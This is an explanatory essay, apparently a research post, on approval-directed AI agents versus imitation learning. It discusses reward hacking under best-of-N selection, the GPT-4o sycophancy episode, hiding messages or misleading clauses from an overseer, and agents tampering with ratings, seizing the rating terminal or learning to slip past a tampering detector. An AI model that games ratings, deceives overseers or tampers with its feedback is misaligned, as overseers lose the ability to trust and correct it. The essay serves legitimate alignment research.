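As with ratings, Hugh takes part only occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake. When he does, everything pauses before Arthur's action happens. Hugh studies the situation and Eva's model of it, then produces his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva tries to tell the two actions apart. Arthur always chooses as if this check were about to take place.

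Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely, because neither AI system is trained on results in the world. Only Hugh chooses actions for their results. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she can attribute it to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it. This protection is limited by Eva's ability to recognize such actions.

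The game can teach Arthur only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. Christiano calls this their "intersection", and it can be much weaker than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a less extreme case. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Eva learns that any player who collects a star is human, so the machine spends its time trying to collect stars and scores very little, though it could have matched the person's score by other means. If the person stops collecting stars, whatever the stars were worth is lost, but Eva has to find another difference and the machine can learn the rest of the game.

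Hugh also has to understand what Eva is looking for, either from an explanation or by trial and error. If the difference is that he collects a star, he can simply stop collecting it. If the machine takes a path through the game that is hard for a person to follow, Hugh may need an AI assistant to help him play more like a machine.

### Maximizing a score instead

The other fix in *Against mimicry* is to have the machine maximize something instead of matching the person. It could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or it could choose actions that an overseer scores highly. If the overseer gives 0.9 for stacking the blocks slowly and 0 for a collapsed pile, the robot stacks the blocks, even though nobody has shown it how to do so slowly. Christiano calls maximization a sensible response and the only one that researchers really understood when he wrote. But he wanted to avoid some of its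 possible problems, and he thought it was worth spending time on fixing direct imitation.

Developers of language models commonly combine imitation with reward by training a model to earn reward while penalizing its KL divergence from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the base model is a learned predictor of a trusted person, this penalty doesn't reliably stop the trained model from doing things that person wouldn't do. The blocks arithmetic suggests one way it can fail. If the predictor gives a bad action one chance in a thousand, a model that always takes that action has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the predictor. A large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for that divergence, even if the real person would never have taken the action.

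### Copying an overseer who has help

The same difficulty arises again when the overseer becomes more capable. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of copies of the current model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways to use this setup to train the next model. In *imitative amplification*, the new model learns to give the answers the person and her helpers would give. In *approval-based amplification*, it learns to give the answers they would rate most highly. Either way, copies of the new model then become the person's helpers, and the process repeats.

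Suppose the person consults the model a hundred times to answer one question. To copy her answer, the model has to do the work of all those consultations, and of her own thinking, by itself. Hubinger expects that a model could compress much of this work, and says it must for the method to be practical. But the model may be unable to reproduce some answers. Suppose she solves a certain kind of problem with an intricate proof 95% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 5%. The model can't produce her proof, but it could produce a longer and simpler one that she never gives. By the measure used for the blocks, its best imitation is to say "I don't know" every time.

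This was reportedly one reason why Christiano and Ought, a research organisation working on amplification, moved from imitation towards approval. Christiano thought that copying an overseer who had outgrown the model would give poor results without a sophisticated definition of "close". The overseer could instead simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, making them harder until the model stops learning and then easing off. This would be another form of meeting halfway, and would also risk leaving out whatever the model can't follow.

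William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, expects imitation to learn faster from good human examples and to produce fewer surprises, but expects reinforcement learning on ratings to do better when the examples are hard to reproduce. He also argues that the two methods can lead to the same result. If the overseer answers a question by trying many possible answers and keeping the one it rates highest, a perfect copy will give highly rated answers too. Wei Dai objected in the same discussion that, for safety, an overseer might deliberately limit its search, and a proper imitation would then do the same.

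Hubinger has argued for trying imitative amplification first, because it is easier to describe a perfectly trained model, which would behave like HCH, the endless arrangement of people consulting copies of people. Everyone in HCH is human, and the designers can choose the people and tell them what not to do. When models are trained on approval instead, the arrangement alternates people with models that each try to win the approval of the people and models below them. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that this arrangement is safe, especially since the models might game the ratings.

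His comparison assumes unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Christiano's objection applies to any model short of that limit. Hubinger expects imitation to work well for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, and less well for fine motor control, which the block-stacking robot needs. But an overseer with enough helpers could become too capable for its model to imitate on cognitive tasks too.

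Hubinger also notes that approval could lead back to HCH if the person first wrote her own answer and then rated the model's by how close it came. He doubts this would prevent gaming, because she would still see the model's answer, and seeing it could change how she thinks about the rating. She would also need to decide what counts as close, including whether an answer she would never have written is closer to her best work than one of her own failures.

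## Whether rating actions keeps the safety of copying

An agent that takes the highest-rated action can regularly choose one that a faithful copy of a person would almost never take. If the overseer overrates a harmful action, that mistake may lead the agent to choose it, because the agent follows the ratings whether or not they are deserved.

### One harmful action in a thousand

Suppose an agent draws N candidate actions independently from the same source and takes the one its overseer rates highest. Each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and the overseer mistakenly rates every harmful action above every harmless one. The agent avoids harm only if all N candidates are harmless, so the chance that it chooses a harmful action is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

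| Candidates | Copy | Top-rated action, if harmful ones outscore everything | Top-rated action, if 1 harmless action in 100 outscores the harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.003% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% | practically 0 |

A copy takes a single action drawn from the source, so its risk stays at 0.1% per decision. Over 1,000 decisions it would do harm about once, compared with about 632 times for an agent that compared 1,000 candidates for each decision.

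Real agents may do better or worse than this. If many candidates are variations on one idea, they aren't independent, and each new one adds less risk. But after an action is rated highly, reinforcement learning makes similar actions more likely, so an agent that stumbles on a rare mistake may soon use it regularly.

In the last column, some harmless actions are rated above the harmful ones. The risk still rises at first as the agent considers more candidates, but 1,000 candidates usually include about ten of those harmless actions, and the agent takes one of them. A wide search is therefore most dangerous when the overseer mistakenly gives harmful actions her highest ratings.

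*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit of the same form for *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model (a learned stand-in for human ratings) picks the one to return. It proves that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the ratings can change the average true quality of the chosen answer by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ of the range from worst to best. A small test can therefore miss the fault, because with 32 candidates, a fault in the top thousandth of the ratings can lower the average by only about 3% of the range.

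Christiano accepted the general point when readers discussed his 2014 essay. He wrote that even if a dumb process generates the actions, a long enough search will find some that Hugh misjudges. Ideally, Hugh would be smarter than the process that generates the actions.

### What the overseer has to know

A smarter overseer may still not know enough to rate an action correctly. Arbital's *Informed oversight* considers a strong agent that rates a weaker agent's actions, and calls this problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. If the weaker agent can't predict which way the overseer's ratings are wrong, it serves her well by maximizing them. But while choosing an action, it may have thought of something she never did, and may therefore know that she will rate the action too highly.

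Christiano gives the example of an agent that has to draw an original picture and cheats by altering an existing one. The agent can do this after seeing a single picture, but the overseer would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to rule out cheating.

The Arbital article has a similar case in which the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if it has many solutions, hers probably won't match the agent's, and she can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to a valid solution. In another case, she wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. She can't detect such messages, so she has to score pictures the same whether or not they contain them, and the agent has no reason to leave them out.

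Ratings are therefore safe only if the overseer knows whatever the agent knows about whether the action she is rating is good. The Sudoku agent can ensure this by showing her its full solution. A commenter on the article notes that this doesn't work for the cat pictures. Someone who knows about a hidden message can prove it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture has none, so the overseer needs the agent to volunteer evidence against its own action.

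Christiano suggested paying the agent for such evidence, by training it to maximize the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objects that this goes wrong when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the agent faces the earlier choice between an honest supply contract and one with a clause that the overseer will misread:

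| Choice | Rating | Informativeness | Sum | Sum if informativeness counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest contract | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Misleading contract, clause not mentioned | 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.29 | 1.59 |
| Misleading contract, clause explained | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

With the plain sum, the agent picks the misleading contract and doesn't mention the clause. If informativeness counts double, it explains the clause but still picks that contract, because it gives the agent more to explain. The commenter on Arbital also expected that an agent that chooses its own actions and is rewarded for information would favour actions that come with a lot of information.

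Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale she doesn't understand. Christiano answered that this rule would exclude actions that work for reasons that are hard to discover. He also doubted the rule was clear, because any real action has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't.

Christiano's main hope is that the overseer can see how the agent reached its decision. If the agent is looking for a way to exploit her biases, she can see this and guard against that particular attack. Wei Dai objected that the agent may exploit her biases without trying to. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it could produce an agent whose thoughts about some unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in her judgement. Such an agent would have no intent to deceive for her to find.

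Hubinger replied that he expects training to change a model slowly and continuously. An overseer could then inspect successive versions, find where the problem began, and retrain from just before that point. He accepted that this won't work if the agent can easily learn to fool the overseer without first showing anything that looks unacceptable.

### Whether approval fails gracefully

Christiano's claim that approval fails gracefully rests partly on his expectation that an apathetic Hugh would get a lackadaisical agent and quickly notice the problem. Whether he is right depends on how apathy affects Hugh's ratings. If Hugh gives every action 0.5, or rates every action too high by the same amount, a search has nothing to exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that in learned ratings, an error of the second kind leaves the order of the options unchanged,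 so more selection does no systematic damage. But if Hugh only glances at each action, the agent will choose whatever looks best at a glance. A wide search may find a bad action that looks excellent, so Hugh may be slow to notice the problem.

Christiano also argues more broadly that approval-direction is robust to mistakes in the agent's model of people. On Arbital he writes that an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. He pictures the right interpretation of her preferences as surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough interpretations. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater, he argues, will ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, which will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

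Yudkowsky objects that a machine might learn to predict people by a rule such as "people take and approve of actions that maximize expected utility". It would then have to work out what counts as utility, how likely various things are, and how people reason about choices, and it could get any of these slightly wrong. The resulting rule might fit everything people ordinarily do but imply, in an unfamiliar situation, that killing the users maximizes utility, and the machine would then predict that people approve of killing them.

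Christiano wasn't persuaded. This prediction would look comically bad to a human, so he thinks the disagreement is about how hard it is for a machine to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain. He expects it to be easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

His reply is convincing for an action that plainly kills the user, but less so when the deadly effect is hard to see, because the predictor would have to detect the effect before it could predict her disapproval. Ryan Carey raised a related problem in the same discussion. He agreed that actions near the good-enough ones might also be good if the agent draws them from the range of things people do. But he expected an optimizing agent to find extreme cases that nobody foresaw, some of which could be catastrophic. Even a predictor that is right about 999 actions in 1,000 can be unsafe if the agent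 searches for the one it gets wrong.

### Following ratings and seeking them

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has made one argument that favours approval-directed agents and another that counts against them. In the first, he notes that the agent does what a trained predictor recommends at each step, and that nobody has selected its policy for how much approval it collects. He thinks only a very specific kind of policy would seek power or resources as a means to other ends, and that such policies are vanishingly unlikely without maximization, which reliably produces them. Errors in the predictor would therefore make the agent less useful, but almost certainly wouldn't turn it against people.

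The agent is still a maximizer, since it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Turner's argument is a reason not to expect the predictor's errors to add up to a hostile strategy over many steps. It is a much weaker reason to expect the agent to avoid a single bad action that the predictor overrates.

In his later argument, Turner warns that an agent built to get high scores from a grader has a reason to look for inputs that fool the grader. He compares an agent that wants diamonds with one that wants a high score from a program that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An accidental overestimate might mislead either agent. But the second agent's training rewarded it for high scores, so it has learned about the grader and may well think of studying the grader's code. The first has learned to think of plans about diamonds, and Turner would be surprised if it proposed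 attacking its own estimates. He groups approval-directed agents with the agent that wants high scores.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the post on MONA, replied that both agents choose plans by the output of some evaluating model, and that either could be safe if that model detects plans that would trick it. He also asked how training would produce an agent that wants diamonds, since it might instead want something that accompanied diamonds during training. He and Turner disagreed partly about degree. Turner rated it "extremely hard" to get good results from an agent that serves a grader and "hard" from one that acts on its own values. He guessed that Shah would say "very hard" and "hard".

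How much Turner's warning applies depends on how developers build the agent. If the candidate actions in Christiano's original design come from a source that never learned from Hugh's ratings, nothing in the agent has learned to fool the predictor, though an agent that compares many actions may still choose one the predictor rates too highly. In chatbot training, reinforcement adjusts the model that produces the answers, so that model can learn what its graders get wrong.

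### A chatbot that learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

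Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make answers look preferable instead of improving them. Searching for high ratings goes wrong in the same way. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is enough to reinforce flattery, even if the model doesn't plan many steps ahead.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found few problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

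The model actively did what users rewarded, including things that were bad for them, whereas Christiano had expected an inattentive overseer to produce a lackadaisical agent. He was more accurate in expecting such mistakes to come to light quickly. OpenAI's evaluations missed this one, but the company found and reversed it within days.

The GPT‑4o case is weaker evidence against the approval-directed agent in his essay, because Hugh considers each action at length and a thumbs-up is usually a quick reaction. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The company had also changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

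### How quality changes as selection grows

Researchers have used tasks with checkable answers to measure what happens when a system searches harder for high ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against an imperfect reward model, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, can eventually lower quality as judged by a better model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback can slow the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

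In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, write up to 512 answers to each question, and used a learned reward model to pick one. They also tried lowering the rating of unusual answers. They detected these by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unfamiliar to the reward model.

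| Test | Rating alone, at the best N | Rating alone, N = 512 | Rating minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the rating alone, accuracy at 512 answers was below its peak on all three tests, and on BigBench-Hard it fell by nine-tenths. The last column shows the results when the system ignores the ratings and picks the most typical answer. At 512 answers, this was more accurate than the rating alone on every test. It also beat the combination of rating and penalty on two of the three, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the second network only on GSM8K.

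Gui and colleagues show that whether such a decline happens depends on how common extreme errors are in the reward model. Suppose each rating is the true quality, which has an upper limit, plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting more strongly for high ratings keeps improving the result. If extreme errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off. If they are more common still, the highest ratings eventually have almost no relation to quality, and the chosen answer is no better on average than one picked at random.

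These results assume that the size of the errors doesn't depend on answer quality. When errors are largest for bad answers, selection can do worse than chance even if the errors are normally distributed. In simulations with such errors, selection got worse even with a reward model whose rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders answers, was 0.828. A reward model can therefore score well on an ordinary test and still be bad at picking the best of many answers.

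Gui and colleagues found few declines in real data. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public sets of 32 answers per question, and the only declines were in code generation. These data can't rule out a decline at 1,000 answers, since a fault in the top thousandth of the ratings would barely show at 32.

The researchers also tested four reward models on 256 answers to each mathematics problem, both with and without the question. Accuracy clearly declined in only one case, when a reward model was given only the answers to MATH-500. Its choices were most accurate with 4 candidates and about 6 percentage points less accurate with 256. Missing information, the cause that the argument about informed oversight would predict, can't be the whole explanation, because the decline was no longer statistically clear when the researchers kept the usual format and masked the text of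 the question.

Training against a flawed score can also make a model worse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning on a proxy reward lowered a legal-reasoning model's accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test examples. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

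### Which restraints help

An approval-directed agent can keep the limited foresight of an agent that copies people if each choice depends only on the overseer's judgement of that action and the agent can't influence her judgement. But it loses the assurance that harmful actions will be as rare as they are among people. Developers can recover part of that assurance by limiting how far the ratings move the agent away from what people do.

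Carey mentions *quantilizing*, in which the agent ranks the actions a person might take and picks at random from the top fraction. If it draws from the top tenth, it can't take any action more than ten times as often as the person would. In the example where one action in a thousand is harmful, the chance of harm is at most 1%, no matter how many candidates the agent considers. If it draws from the top hundredth, the limit is 10%. The agent needs a good model of what people do, and it gives up the very best actions along with the worst mistakes.

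The KL penalty for moving away from a baseline model works more gradually. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a small example in which a model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The third is the least acceptable, but it gets the highest reward because of a spurious feature. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

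Suppose the third answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the best answer's. With λ = 1, the best answer is still about 22 times as common as the third. With λ = 0.03, the third answer is slightly more common, and with λ = 0.01 it is about 900 times as common. The penalty therefore helps only if it is strong compared with the reward for the mistake.

Developers can also search less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, beyond which more selection distorts a model's output without improving its true quality. Gui and colleagues use part of the data to choose a cap on N and the rest to check that the cap helps. To do this, they need to know which answers are really good. On a mathematics test they can look up the correct answers, but an overseer who has misread a contract doesn't know that her rating is wrong.

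Yu and colleagues criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of selected answers close to the baseline, because these methods penalize all unusual answers equally, including good ones. Their penalty depends on how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model, so a high rating can still outweigh it. But on BigBench-Hard, their system did better when it ignored the ratings and chose the most typical answer.

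## Whether the agent can influence its own ratings

The mistakes discussed so far were the overseer's own, such as misreading a contract or glancing at an action that needed study. An agent may also be able to cause mistakes. It can earn a high rating by doing what its overseer likes, but also by changing her mind, taking over the terminal where she enters ratings, or editing the recorded ratings. Such tampering can arise without malicious intent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is and learns to do whatever raises the satisfaction he reports. Over time, it may learn to make him easier to please.

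### What Arthur is meant to ignore

Christiano claimed in his 2014 essay that Arthur would not try to manipulate Hugh's judgments. When readers doubted this, he gave an example. Suppose action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X, whether or not his ratings are inflated. If Hugh normally rates X 0.6 and Y 0.7, he rates them 0.8 and 0.9 after Arthur does X.

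An agent that maximizes the rating it receives does X, because it expects a rating of 0.8 from X and only 0.7 from Y. It expects 0.8 because X inflates Hugh's ratings before he enters one. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give the two actions in the same state. Hugh would rate Y 0.1 higher whether his ratings are normal or inflated, so Arthur does Y whatever it believes about Hugh's state.

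To make this comparison, Arthur needs ratings for actions it didn't take. If Hugh rates only what Arthur has just done, Hugh's ratings are inflated whenever he rates X and normal whenever he rates Y. The record then shows 0.8 for X and 0.7 for Y, and a model fitted to it will predict a higher rating for X. So Hugh must also sometimes rate Y when Arthur did X, and X when Arthur did Y.

### Predictions that make themselves true

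One reader asked about an argument that would convert Hugh to an alien set of values and make him give Arthur top ratings. Wouldn't Arthur show it to him? Christiano replied that four ratings matter here. Suppose they are as follows:

| Action | Hugh as he is now | Hugh after reading the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Show the argument | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A short-sighted reward maximizer compares 0.9, the rating for doing nothing and leaving Hugh alone, with 1.0, the rating for showing the argument and converting him. It shows the argument. Arthur doesn't credit either action with its effect on Hugh. It estimates the probability p that Hugh will be converted and uses the same p for both actions:

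Do nothing: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p

Show the argument: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p

At p = 1%, the expected rating is about 0.89 for doing nothing and 0.11 for showing the argument. At p = 99%, the ratings are about 0.21 and 0.99. Arthur switches from doing nothing to showing the argument when p passes 50%.

However, p depends on what Arthur will do. Whether Arthur expects to do nothing or to show the argument, the action it expects to take looks best, so either expectation makes itself true. Christiano thought the lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine which expectation Arthur forms. He still saw a difference between Arthur and the reward maximizer, which converts Hugh whenever it can't get the top rating some other way.

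The loop can also involve future ratings if someone can enter them late. Arthur might predict that a later Arthur will escape, take over the terminal, and give high ratings to whatever helped it escape. If Arthur follows those predicted ratings now, it helps cause the escape. An outsider could exploit the same loop by displacing Hugh and then approving of every action that helped displace him. Christiano thought outsiders were the main remaining danger, since Arthur has no reason of its own to start the loop.

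He proposed keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. If an action is one line of a message, Arthur can't take over the terminal and enter a rating in one step. But the reader had already pointed out that the length of a step depends on the model Arthur learns. Arthur might cut the connection to the terminal and then spend weeks gaining access to it. If no rating arrives in the meantime, Arthur may treat all of that as one step.

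Christiano's other protection was to define an action's rating as the one Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. The action then can't influence its own rating, although an earlier action or an outsider may already have influenced Hugh. If Hugh rates whole plans instead of small actions, the danger of a one-step takeover returns, but Christiano considered this an easier case because Hugh can watch the plan unfold and take other precautions.

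### Judging plans by the present overseer

Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), compares approval-direction with an older remedy for *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. A standard reinforcement learner tries to maximize the reward it predicts it will receive, so it has an incentive to hack whatever supplies that reward. Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". The remedy is for the agent to judge each plan with its current utility function. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers rewriting its utility function to give everything the highest score. Its current function gives this plan a low score because the plan produces no extra diamonds.

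This remedy isn't enough if the utility function measures how much a person likes the plan, because the agent can usually manipulate the person. Demski calls this the hard problem. Approval-direction applies the same remedy again by having the present overseer judge the plan. Hugh would approve after being brainwashed, but at present he doesn't want to be brainwashed.

Demski prefers such design changes to penalizing each known trick. For example, an agent might try to satisfy a recognizer that has learned from examples to identify successful bridge-building. The agent could play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can add examples with a television set and label them as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance, especially if the agent keeps learning and the recognizer doesn't.

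Demski describes another mistake that adding more examples won't correct. The system might learn that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in my training data". This fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. To rule it out, people would have to label the same situation both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Arthur's model of Hugh could make a similar mistake by predicting what someone enters in Hugh's file instead of what Hugh thinks. Demski tentatively suggests asking people to classify invented examples, set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. More generally, he wants people to judge the system's hypotheses, which requires the system to explain them in terms people understand.

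Demski says it is difficult to trust an approval-directed agent's learned model of the overseer, and difficult for such an agent to compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes, who revived the comparison in 2026, shares Demski's worry about the learned model. A person couldn't judge enough plans, and might not understand even one of them, because an AI system expresses its plans in terms of its own model of the world.

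Byrnes treats the difficulty of competing as a problem of knowledge. Hugh can be impressed by a result he would never have predicted when he judges it from outside the agent, but if a model of Hugh judges plans inside the agent, Hugh's ignorance limits which plans the agent can pursue. In Byrnes's example, an AI system inventing nanotechnology considers whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh doesn't know what that means, so the model of him can't judge whether the plan is any good.

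A commenter suggested rewarding the system for explaining strange concepts in a way that the simulated Hugh understands. The system must have built such a concept from others, some of which may be closer to what Hugh knows. If it can't explain the concept at all, the concept may be nonsense, and Hugh should reject it. This would help with concepts that are merely unfamiliar, but Hugh would also reject sound ones that he can't follow.

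### The argument from pride

Byrnes argues that human pride already works roughly this way. When Alex considers deceiving Hugh, a man he greatly admires, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan. This imagined Hugh has the role that Demski gives to the present overseer.

Byrnes thinks this comes from an innate reward in the human brain, which he calls *Approval Reward*. On this hypothesis, Alex gets a small burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself as honest, because he admires someone who values honesty. Byrnes says people sometimes act on such pride when they are confident nobody will find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. Someone planning to get as much approval as possible wouldn't do that.

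Commenters questioned how much this implies for AI:

- Imagined approval may drift away from what is actually good, with no feedback to correct it. This is especially likely if the admired figure is dead or fictional.
- Some people may do good only because their intelligence is limited. If developers limit an AI system's intelligence to keep it safe, someone else can copy the design and remove the limit.
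- Alex's honesty may partly serve long-term cooperation, since the real Hugh would turn against him if he discovered the deception.
- People take pride in the approval of whole groups. Many copies of an AI system might come to value one another's approval instead of people's, and their shared values might then drift.

Byrnes replied to the first two points that he isn't proposing to copy human pride into a machine. He argued that if even a few people sometimes act this way, a brain can do it, and he can study how. Asked about overseers who know less than the agent, he answered that a string theorist may try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although neither could evaluate string theory. This makes the overseer's ignorance a less serious problem for traits such as honesty, which the overseer can still care about, but it doesn't help the agent decide which line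 of research is worth pursuing.

Another objection came from a reader of Byrnes's earlier essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). People may have few chances to cheat their own sense of pride, because they can't edit their own minds and they find other people hard to fool. An AI system might be able to edit its own mind and fool people. Byrnes answered that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in artificial general intelligence, though he had no proof that it couldn't. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, written after several more months of work on the question, he still calls designing a suitable reward an unsolved problem.

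### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues developed a training algorithm, *decoupled approval*, from the idea of rating actions the agent did not take. In a slower method, the agent describes an action to a person, waits for her rating, and only then acts, so an action that tampers with the ratings happens too late to affect its own. Decoupled approval gives a similar benefit without making the agent wait.

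At each step, the agent observes the state s and makes two independent draws from its policy π. One is the action a, which it takes. The other is the query k, which the overseer rates. She gives k the true rating δ(s, k), but the agent may receive a corrupted rating d̃, because a may have interfered with the process. The agent then adjusts θ, the numbers that define its policy:

θ ← θ + α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

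Here ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely, and α sets the size of the change. A high rating therefore makes k, not a, more likely in future. If the agent used the same action for both a and k, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from approval.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. In symbols, d̃ = δ(s, k) + c, where c depends on the state that a leads to, but not on k. Pressing a button that adds 10 to the next rating is an example. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average update splits into two parts:

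E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always zero, because an agent can't make every action more likely at once. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, and the average update is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

One of Uesato and colleagues' test cases shows this with two actions. The correct rating is 1 for the desired action and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. Ordinary approval training therefore records 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers on half its steps, its queries about the desired action receive 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and its queries about tampering receive 0 + 5 = 5. The agent learns to prefer the desired action, even though its overseer never noticed the tampering.

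The method also needs a correction when the agent learns a table of action values (Q-learning) instead of adjusting its policy directly. During periods when the agent favours tampering, it often tampers and often asks about tampering. Across training, queries about tampering therefore coincide with inflated ratings, even though the agent draws its action and its query independently at each step. The algorithm corrects for this by making smaller updates for queries it was more likely to make. With the correction, the agent favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs of the two-action test. Without it, this happened in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval Q-learning it never happened.

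Decoupling can't protect against every kind of corruption. If tampering replaces all ratings with the same number, for example, the agent has nothing to learn from. The theory also assumes that the overseer's true ratings are accurate and take long-term consequences into account, so that the agent can take the highest-rated action at each step.

### Tests in a world with movable ratings

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where ratings are stored as the distance between two physical blocks. The agent can change a rating by pushing or carrying a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

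The approval ratings came from a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. The network didn't penalize tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
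| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from short-sighted training on approval, the subject of MONA's later theorem on control incentives. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but tampered if they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling then cut tampering by a further half to two-thirds. With *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly as the update rule above does, decoupling brought the rate down to that of the agent with secure rewards. That agent had no reason to tamper and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident.

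The tampering detector failed as Demski's argument would predict. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In another REALab task, decoupling made no clear difference. The network that supplied the ratings had learned to avoid tampering, and every approval-trained agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. But in a test on 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of its approver's return in every one, while the version without decoupling did so in 35%.

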